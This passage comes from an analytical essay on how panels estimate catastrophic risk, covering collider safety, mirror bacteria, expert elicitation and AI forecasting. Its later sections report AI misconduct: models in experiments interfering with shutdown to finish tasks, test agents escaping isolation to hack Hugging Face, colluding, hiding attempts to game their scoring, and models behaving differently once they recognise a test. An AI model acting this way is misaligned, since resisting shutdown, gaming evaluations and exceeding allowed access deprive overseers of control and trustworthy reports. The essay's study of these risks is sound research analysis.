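A dangerous black hole would therefore have to be stable and neutral. Even that kind would stop inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser than the Earth. In theories where space-time has five or six dimensions, such black holes would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers can still see the stars. In theories with seven or more dimensions, a black hole would grow so slowly that the Earth would be safe for billions of years.

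For strangelets, the reviewers used data from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an American machine that had been running since 2000. Its collisions behave like a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, and the reviewers thought a strangelet was about as likely to form there as an ice cube. Collisions at the LHC would be at least as hot. They said the first thousand or so heavy-ion collisions at the LHC would be enough for an initial check of the furnace model.

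### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was no basis for concern but gave no probability. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, later mentioned a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). When a figure is that small, the chance that the argument behind it is wrong also matters.

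Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, answer it with a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report normally gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, and the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe still happens is then 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or just under one in a billion. To calculate the probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens, someone has to judge how likely the catastrophe would be if the argument failed. Ord and colleagues try one in a thousand, which gives 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from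 the possibility that the argument is flawed.

The next table repeats the calculation with other values for that judgment and leaves everything else the same.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Second term | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a thousand | 1 in a million | about 1 in a million |
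| 1 in ten | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

The total varies by a factor of 100,000, although the safety report's own calculation never changes.

One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of how often scientific arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received the same scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know a patient's life may depend on the dose. Nuclear weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo test of 1954 to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out reactions of one form of lithium. The ozone modellers made a similar mistake by leaving out reactions on cloud particles.

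The example of RHIC is less convincing. An influential analysis had put the risk from strangelets there below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to a 0.3% chance that something was wrong. Five years after the machine started, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the analysis had ignored survivorship. But their corrected bound, below one in a trillion per year, was lower than the original. If Thomas is right that survivorship needs no correction, ignoring it was not a flaw.

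A second, independent argument can reduce the problem. If two unrelated arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praised the black-hole analysis for this reason, since the evidence from old stars does not depend on Hawking radiation, but they still thought more work was necessary. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good grounds for a figure that low.

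A critic might object that this reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, because no argument can prove with certainty that doing so is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that a falling pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The reply is sensible, but it makes P(X|not A) depend on how plausible specialists find the mechanism, so a formula meant to correct expert arguments still relies on expert judgment.

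The correction also reduces extreme pessimism. Suppose someone argues that superintelligence would cause human extinction with 99% probability. A panel might think this argument has a one-in-five chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 10% if it is. The panel's overall estimate would be 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 81%. A panel would need to be very sure of an argument before reporting a probability close to zero or one.

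### Mirror bacteria and the burden of proof

The collider review worked because similar collisions had already happened many times in nature. Biologists had no such record when they recently assessed mirror bacteria, which have never existed. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed amino acids, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* that nobody should make one. Stanford, where four of them work, stressed that creating whole mirror organisms was not imminent (Stanford, 2024).

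The warning came with a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, the case rests largely on existing experiments and established biology. Enzymes and immune receptors recognise other molecules by their shape, so they often cannot act on mirror versions. An immune system might not detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack it. Drug developers already use mirror molecules because the body is slow to break them down.

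Mirror bacteria would also have a disadvantage, because they could digest fewer of the nutrients around them. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that, with few natural enemies, they might still multiply on scarce food, and that engineers could enable them to use more nutrients. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, from the Russian-language outlet KZ24, British advisers also questioned how easily mirror bacteria could infect ordinary cells, because the mirror structure that helps them evade the immune system might also make infection harder.

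The researchers did not estimate the probability of a disaster. One of them, the biochemist Michael Kay, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that they lacked the information for a definitive estimate. Another, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said they had hoped to find a fatal flaw in their logic but "could not find one", according to CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*.

Relman's claim is much weaker than the physicists' claim, because Ellis and colleagues had to rule out every path to disaster, while the biologists only had to show that one might exist. The possibility of error therefore undermines the biologists' argument less. Even a panel that gave it a 90% chance of being wrong would be left with a one-in-ten chance that mirror bacteria were as dangerous as feared. The policy also puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to make the organism, as the public statement on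 superintelligence does for AI.

Institutions have responded quickly. Scientists have held conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund requested the workshop behind the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The people who issued the warning also organise meetings through the fund, so the workshop was not a fully independent check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief for the Secretary-General, puts the first mirror organism at least a decade away and calls for a global forum to define "red lines" before then. British government advisers recommended preventing the development of such organisms, and several philanthropic funders have said they will not pay for it, according to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*.

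In the RAND Corporation study *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue against waiting for more evidence, because they expect few reliable early warnings and the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible. They want the United States to work with China on shared restraint and to commit publicly to not making mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying.

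So a panel can win support for restraint without an observational record, at least when restraint requires giving up little. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria don't believe anyone is now trying to make them, and the proposed limits would still allow useful mirror molecules. Developers of advanced AI are already competing to build more capable systems and would lose far more from a ban. An AI panel would also have less science to work from. Immunologists can test how a receptor responds to a mirror molecule, but no known experiment on present models would reveal how a superintelligence would respond to a safeguard.

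### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

When specialists cannot settle a question by argument, a panel can use expert elicitation, a structured way to collect and combine their probabilities. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's version, the experts first take a test.

1. An analyst collects questions from the experts' own field to which the analyst knows the answers and the experts do not.
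2. For each question, every expert gives three values. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third.
3. The analyst counts how often the true answers fall in each of the four intervals these values create. With 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should get about 1, 9, 9 and 1.
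4. A statistical test gives the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. This is the calibration score.
5. The analyst multiplies it by a score for information, which is higher for narrower ranges. The product is the expert's weight, but experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight at all.
6. The experts answer the real questions in the same form, and the analyst averages their distributions using these weights.

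An expert whose counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2 gets a calibration score of about 0.62. An overconfident expert with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, whose ranges miss the truth half the time, gets about 0.00014. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets more than 4,000 times the weight of the second. The method therefore often relies on a few people, who are not necessarily the most eminent.

Jonathan Bamber, Cooke and colleagues used it in 2019 to estimate how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea by 2100. They questioned 22 specialists at workshops in the United States and Britain.

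| Warming by 2100 | Median rise from ice sheets | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Once the other causes of sea level rise were included, the 90% range for the warmer case extended to a total of more than 2 metres. The IPCC drew on this study and a model of collapsing ice cliffs for the low-confidence worst case in its 2021 report. This is a partial counterexample to premise 3, that only measurements can confer authority, because governments approved a summary that relied partly on elicited judgments, though only for its worst case.

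The test questions make the ice-sheet figures more credible because they concern the same ice sheets and the same physics. An analyst could test AI specialists with questions about how well existing models perform, but it is much less certain that specialists who do well on those questions also have good judgment about superintelligence.

### AI surveys and tournaments

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers, collecting answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They did not weight respondents by accuracy. The median probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human control, was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Most invited researchers did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the question.

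The year before, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had run a more elaborate exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 specialists in AI and other global risks. Participants worked first alone, then in a team from their own group, then in a mixed team, and finally read another team's reasoning. They could win money for persuading others. Because no one could be paid for correctly predicting human extinction, FRI rewarded participants on distant questions for predicting one another's forecasts.

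AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the results for extinction caused by AI by 2100.

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Months of argument changed few minds. The estimates are also old, since the tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites another study, in which people sceptical of AI risk put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and people concerned about it put it at 25%.

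Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked, and both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Both groups had also thought AI unlikely to do as well as it did by mid-2025 on MATH, a standard mathematics test.

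FRI now surveys a standing panel. In "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026), it reports a median 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. FRI has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

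A panel should therefore be wary of treating these dates as cautious. This does not mean that the extinction estimates are too low, because a forecaster who misjudges how soon AI will become powerful can still be right about what it will do afterwards.

### Whether such probabilities can inform policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report the tournament results in an essay that argues against using them. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

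A forecaster could reason inductively, from the frequency of similar events. Insurers can do this with car accidents because they have records of many similar drivers. People have compared human extinction from AI with animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these comparisons are uninformative about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes a related difficulty. Extrapolating from deaths caused by present AI would probably give a very low risk, but for the wrong technology.

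*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either, and someone who has to make a decision cannot wait for better numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the lack of similar cases is a matter of degree. But the *Challenger* engineers had examined seals damaged on earlier flights, so they had better evidence than an AI panel has. The reply gives a panel a reason to use rough estimates but doesn't show that they are accurate.

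The deductive route uses a reliable model of how the event would happen. Astronomers can estimate the risk from very large asteroids, which nobody has seen strike, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. No such model exists for the technology and politics that AI risk depends on. Forecasters can still break the risk into steps, as Bates did in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* to calculate a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Bates also warned that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, because a few very high values can dominate the average. Breaking up the risk makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but most of the inputs are still opinions.

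That leaves subjective probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that even a good track record cannot show whether a forecaster judges very rare events well. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one always reports it and the other never reports less than 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. Telling with confidence which forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

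This is a strong argument against relying on anyone's ability to distinguish 1% from one in a million, but it is weaker for the dispute over AI, which includes estimates such as 25%. The number of forecasts needed to detect exaggeration grows roughly with the inverse fourth power of the lowest probability the forecaster will give. For someone who never went below 25%, a few hundred might be enough. They would not expose a forecaster who exaggerated only the risk from AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who worry about AI are more inclined to take up forecasting.

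Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the trouble comes from asking experts for a single probability. He would ask them how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, how strong the evidence against it is, and how much they do not know, with the three answers adding up to one. An expert who says 25% might mean 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance, or 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance, because in both cases a quarter of the evidence is for a catastrophe. A government could reasonably respond very differently to these two judgments. Lohn's method would stop a panel from presenting ignorance as knowledge, though it would not make the experts' judgments more accurate.

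Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on grounds of legitimacy that governments should not restrict AI development. They think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They add that restrictions would probably increase the risk. A commenter on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse.

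Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, while the biologists who warned about mirror bacteria place it on whoever wants to create the danger. Further measurement will not settle this disagreement, because it is about which mistake is worse. A panel should leave that choice to governments and report what each side's evidence can support.

### What feeds a formal risk model

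Some researchers want to replace free-standing guesses with the kind of risk model engineers use for nuclear plants. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, defines such a model as two linked parts. The first sets out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and the second estimates the likelihood and severity of each step. The paper criticises developers for publishing capability test scores as if they measured risk. A score can help estimate one step, but the harm also depends on who uses the system, what they attack and how well the target is defended.

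Touzet and colleagues propose methods for handling linked errors, which greatly affected the nuclear winter calculation. One is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each step depends on the steps before it. Modellers can run it thousands of times, drawing each input from its uncertainty range, as the Goddard team did with its ozone reactions, and report the spread of results. Under the proposal, developers would build the models and independent experts would audit them. Regulators would then compare the results with a level of risk society had agreed to tolerate.

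The inputs are still the weak point. Touzet and colleagues cite sparse data and rapid change as difficulties, and much of the input they would use comes from structured elicitation. In a companion study of AI-assisted cyberattacks, SaferAI researchers asked human experts, and language models simulating experts, to convert benchmark scores into estimates such as how often an attack would succeed. Cyberattacks are a reasonable place to start because companies and police forces keep records of real attacks, which researchers can use to check parts of the model.

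No such records exist for loss of control of a superintelligence, so the same method would depend on judgment at nearly every step. The choice of judges could affect the result more than the mathematics. In the 2022 tournament, replacing the superforecasters with the AI experts would have raised the median estimate about eightfold. A panel that used a formal model could at least run it separately with each group's numbers and publish both results.

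## What an AI panel can observe today

A formal risk model depends on its inputs, and premise 2 of the objection is that an AI panel has none for the gravest risks. That claim has become easier to check since early 2026, when a UN panel on AI began work. No one on the panel has observed a superintelligence, but its members can draw on measurements of what present systems can do, experiments on how those systems behave, and a serious incident from July 2026.

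### Forty members and no voting rule

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), the resolution that created it, provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country or employer. They must write an annual report on existing research that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They may also publish short thematic briefs, but they may not cover military AI. The UN does not review or approve the findings, according to the panel's *FAQ*. Two members are American and two are Chinese. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

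The resolution contains no rule on consensus or voting. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that governments could not agree on detailed working rules and settled for a vague text. The UN panel's officers have to write its rules of procedure, whereas member governments decide those of the IPCC.

The panel describes its first report as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. At the launch, according to the United Nations transcript, Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern" and the minimum on which all 40 members agree. These descriptions cannot both be right, since a minimum that all members accept would contain no point that any of them rejects. A government reading a sentence about losing control of AI cannot tell whether all the members support it or only most.

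Ressa also said that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. If so, claims about catastrophe were the hardest to get into the report. Brysse and Oreskes suspected a similar pressure in climate assessments. The members wrote the report in about six weeks, so they had little time to resolve disagreements.

The panel's authority is also in doubt for political reasons. The United States objected to its appointment. The Inquirer quotes an American official saying that Washington would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, so few limits on AI would work without its participation.

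### What the panel says about control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. It covers catastrophic risk along with many other subjects, including health, jobs and children's rights. Its main claims about control concern agents, which are AI systems that plan and act with little supervision. The *Preliminary Report* states that the risk of losing control of agents grows as developers give them more freedom, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage that risk. It finds no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence of cases where they did not.

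Bengio says in a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. A panel can responsibly say this without an observational record, because it is a statement about what scientists know now. But it gives a government little information, because science cannot guarantee the safety of most new technologies, and the statement would be equally true if the risk were one in two or one in a million.

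The panel also describes an evidence dilemma: governments can act before they have enough evidence, or wait for clear evidence and risk acting too late. The members call the problem "serious but not insurmountable" and suggest better tests, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and monitoring after release. These would all help people measure a danger sooner after it appears, but would not help if the first clear evidence of the danger is a disaster.

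Near the end, the members give seven examples of subjects on which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions. These include productivity, the labour market, biological weapons and the environmental impact of AI, but not loss of control. The list is only a set of examples, and elsewhere the members describe the control of agents as an unsolved problem, so the omission does not mean that the question is settled. But a government that used the list to find the weakest parts of the science would miss loss of control, which is one of the most important.

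The report covers the future in even less detail. The members sketch short-term, medium-term and long-term developments, ending with agents that improve themselves, but give no dates, assumptions or likelihoods. These sketches are not scenarios or projections in the sense used for climate. The report also does not use the IPCC's confidence scale. The panel had existed for only a few months at the time, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

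### Scenarios of AI progress to 2030

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) is narrower and more detailed. It grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 100 specialists contributed to it. Bengio chaired that project too, and the UN panel cites its report for the evidence dilemma. The two documents agree on a good deal, but readers should not count them as independent assessments.

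The safety report uses four OECD scenarios for the future, all meant to be plausible. In them, AI progress by 2030 has stalled, slowed, continued at about its recent pace or accelerated.

A climate scenario specifies emissions, and a tested model then calculates the warming. The OECD scenarios specify the rate of AI progress, which is what a government would want calculated. To work like climate scenarios, they would have to specify spending, chips and regulation instead, and researchers would need a tested way to calculate AI capability from them. "Scaling laws" provide part of this by predicting how a model's average error falls as developers use more computation and data. But nobody can calculate from that error what the model will be able to do, let alone the probability of a catastrophe.

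The AI scenarios can be checked soon because they run only to 2030. The UN panel uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines about 40 tests. The best score rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch put the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the stall that one scenario describes has not begun. That leaves three scenarios, which cover nearly everything else that could happen. A scenario that ends with a level of capability also does not cover whether people would still be in control at that level.

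### A capability trend and its ceiling

Some of the most widely cited measurements of AI progress come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives AI agents the same tasks. For each model it fits a curve of this form:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task, *t* is the time a skilled person needs for it, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. METR calls *h* the model's 50% time horizon.

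METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

If β is 1, the formula gives a model with a 16-hour horizon a success rate of 80% on four-hour tasks, and 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. A 16-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can be trusted with two days' work. A government that cares about rare failures needs estimates at very high success rates, and these depend most on the formula and least on data.

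METR also says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. The January set had 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, the results give little more than a lower limit on its horizon, much as 167 patients without a reaction give only an upper limit on a drug's risk. The UN panel reports the same problem with other tests, on which a growing number of models get almost perfect scores, so the tests are becoming less informative as the systems become more worrying.

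Extending the trend is also a problem because estimates of its rate differ. The UN panel says horizons have doubled every four to seven months, while METR's January table gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. The next table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and applies each rate for two years, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Doubling time | Horizon after two years | Equivalent for a skilled person |
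|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 170 hours | one month |
| 4 months | about 1,000 hours | six months |
| 89 days | about 4,700 hours | more than two years |

The highest result is about 27 times the lowest, although all three rates come from METR's measurements. A panel could responsibly publish all three as conditional results, as the IPCC does with its projections.

Even a perfect forecast of METR's horizons would cover only part of the risk, because horizons measure only capability. Bengio lists three conditions for losing control: a goal that people did not intend, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that permits it.

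### Shutdown experiments

Researchers can test for the unintended goal in the laboratory. The UN panel reports that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, of the research group Palisade, describe one of the larger experiments in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). They gave 13 language models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. In more than 100,000 trials, several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems. One did so in up to 97% of runs under some conditions. Some interfered even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

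The rates depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, so a milder explanation is that a model told both to finish a task and to accept a shutdown may simply be following the wrong instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, tested this in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The models they examined stopped resisting when told clearly that the shutdown took priority. The Palisade results suggest that clearer wording does not stop every model from resisting.

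The experiment has a known number of trials, so its result is the closest this field has to a proper frequency. But the researchers chose the conditions to provoke the behaviour. The 97% is a rate for one model under one set of instructions, and a panel should not present it as an estimate of how often AI systems resist shutdown in ordinary use. The experiment also tested models from 2025, which developers have since replaced.

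### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of many agents in an environment it had tried to isolate. Between 11 and 13 July, some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

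OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR published a separate review of the agents' behaviour. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* adds that agents hid their attempts to cheat.

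The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, and summarised the brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel distinguishes what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable systems. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat uncertainty about one as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

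They give two explanations. The simpler is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Both could be true, but they call for different remedies. Better isolation would address the first problem, but if the second explanation is right, it would work only until a system was capable enough to get around it.

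The incident is harder to use as a statistic. The agents were in contact with one another, so their choices were no more independent than successive years of nuclear peace. The incident is therefore closer to one event than to 1,200 trials, and the share of agents that joined in (700 of 1,200, or 58%) is not a reliable estimate of the rate. To estimate how often such events happen, a panel would also need the number of comparable tests in which no agent escaped, and nobody has published that figure.

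Even the number of loss-of-control events depends on how the term is defined. The UN panel uses "loss of control" whenever people have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The July incident arguably met that definition, at least while it lasted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and no event has yet met that definition.

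Public lists record some AI incidents. The OECD's monitor, for example, has an entry titled *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). Such lists can include only events that become public, so a rising count might mean more failures or just more disclosure.

The brief, which contains the panel's most direct statement about losing control of AI, also has a weaker standing than its subject deserves. Oweke notes that the panel's thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and the panel released this one in an unedited version.

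On the day of the release, several members warned against apocalyptic language. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said experts still disagree about the extrapolation.

### Whether larger systems fail as smaller ones do

The extrapolation depends first on more capable systems failing in the same ways as present ones. The UN panel's brief gives a reason to expect this. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes its argument that mistakes caused by incompetence become rarer as a system improves, while a system with the wrong goal pursues that goal more effectively. If so, failures like those in July would become more dangerous as systems improve.

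Researchers have also had some success in anticipating the next failure. At a session on the safety report in February 2026, Bengio warned of a growing risk from agents that run for long periods, have access to passwords and the internet, and interact with one another, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Five months later OpenAI's agents did all of this. The warning was broad and concerned systems that developers were already building, so it is better evidence that researchers can anticipate failures months ahead than several generations of AI ahead.

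Some evidence against continuity comes from the models' abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If a task counts as a success only when every step is right, steady improvement in each step can look like a sudden jump.

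Suppose a task has 100 steps and one error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step it will finish 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it will finish 90% of the time. Someone who counted only completed tasks would see almost no successes and then a sudden jump, which they would have seen coming if they had measured the separate steps.

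An escape from human control would succeed only if every step worked, so a long record without one could end abruptly even if every underlying ability had improved smoothly. A panel that knows which steps to measure can learn more from the parts of failed or partial attempts, such as how often agents find a weakness, hide an action or recover from a setback, than from the number of complete disasters.

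Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to the use of extinction probabilities in policy, compare AI with electricity and the internet in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect it to spread slowly through the economy, because organisations have to change how they work and because people are cautious where mistakes could do serious harm. A system would have to be shown to work in less important jobs before anyone gave it a critical one. In their view, failures would therefore appear while they were still small, and society could manage them with familiar methods such as audits, access limits and automatic cut-offs.

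Some of the UN panel's evidence fits this view. Factories got electricity decades before it clearly raised their productivity, and a Danish study found almost no effect of AI on hours or wages. 80,000 Hours says the July incident caused no significant damage, but it regards such incidents as warnings of a possible global catastrophe. The panel's brief found failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, all areas that security specialists know how to improve.

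The incident also exposes a weakness in the argument. The agents broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was still testing them, before anyone had trusted them with a critical job. Slow adoption by customers does not protect against harm that a system causes during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that laboratories should then isolate their tests as carefully as other industries isolate dangerous work, and that a failure with limited damage teaches them to do so.

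Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny that such lessons will carry over. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers can learn by trial and error only until an AI system could overpower humanity, and that after that point a safeguard has to work on the first attempt. They compare this to a space probe, which nobody can repair after launch. Scher and his co-authors hold much the same view.

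If that is right, success with present systems is only weak evidence of safety later. But anyone who treats present failures as a warning must count it as some evidence. Under the rules of probability, if seeing a failure would raise an estimate of the danger, looking for one and not finding it must lower the estimate, though perhaps only slightly. A panel could ask supporters of this view which observations would make them less worried, and ask Narayanan and Kapoor which would make them more worried. If neither side could name any, more monitoring would not settle their dispute.

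### Whether a system behaves differently under test

How much a clean test result should lower the estimate of risk depends on whether the system can recognise a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues studied this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by showing models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

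Other work suggests that some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to deceive its users. The rate of hidden rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced the rule-breaking. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside testing.

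Suppose a panel's members think it equally likely that a training method does or does not produce hidden goals. Suppose also that a test has an 80% chance of revealing suspicious behaviour if the method produces hidden goals, and a 40% chance of a false alarm if it does not. A clean result then lowers the probability of hidden goals from 50% to 25%, and a suspicious one raises it to 67%.

If systems with hidden goals behave well whenever they notice a test, so that the test catches them only 50% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability of hidden goals only to 45%, and a suspicious result raises it only to 56%. Concealment makes both results less informative, the suspicious ones because a larger share of them are false alarms.

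The July incident helps here because the agents broke into real systems rather than staged ones, although they were in a test at the time. METR found that they wanted to understand the scoring program, which suggests that they acted as if they knew they were being tested. Good behaviour in a test might be an act, but an attack on another company is much harder to explain that way. Researchers can also compare a model's conduct in tests with anonymised records of ordinary use, or look for signs of deception in its internal activity. The UN panel considers such methods promising, but outsiders can apply them to closed models only with the developer's help.

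### What developers know and a panel does not

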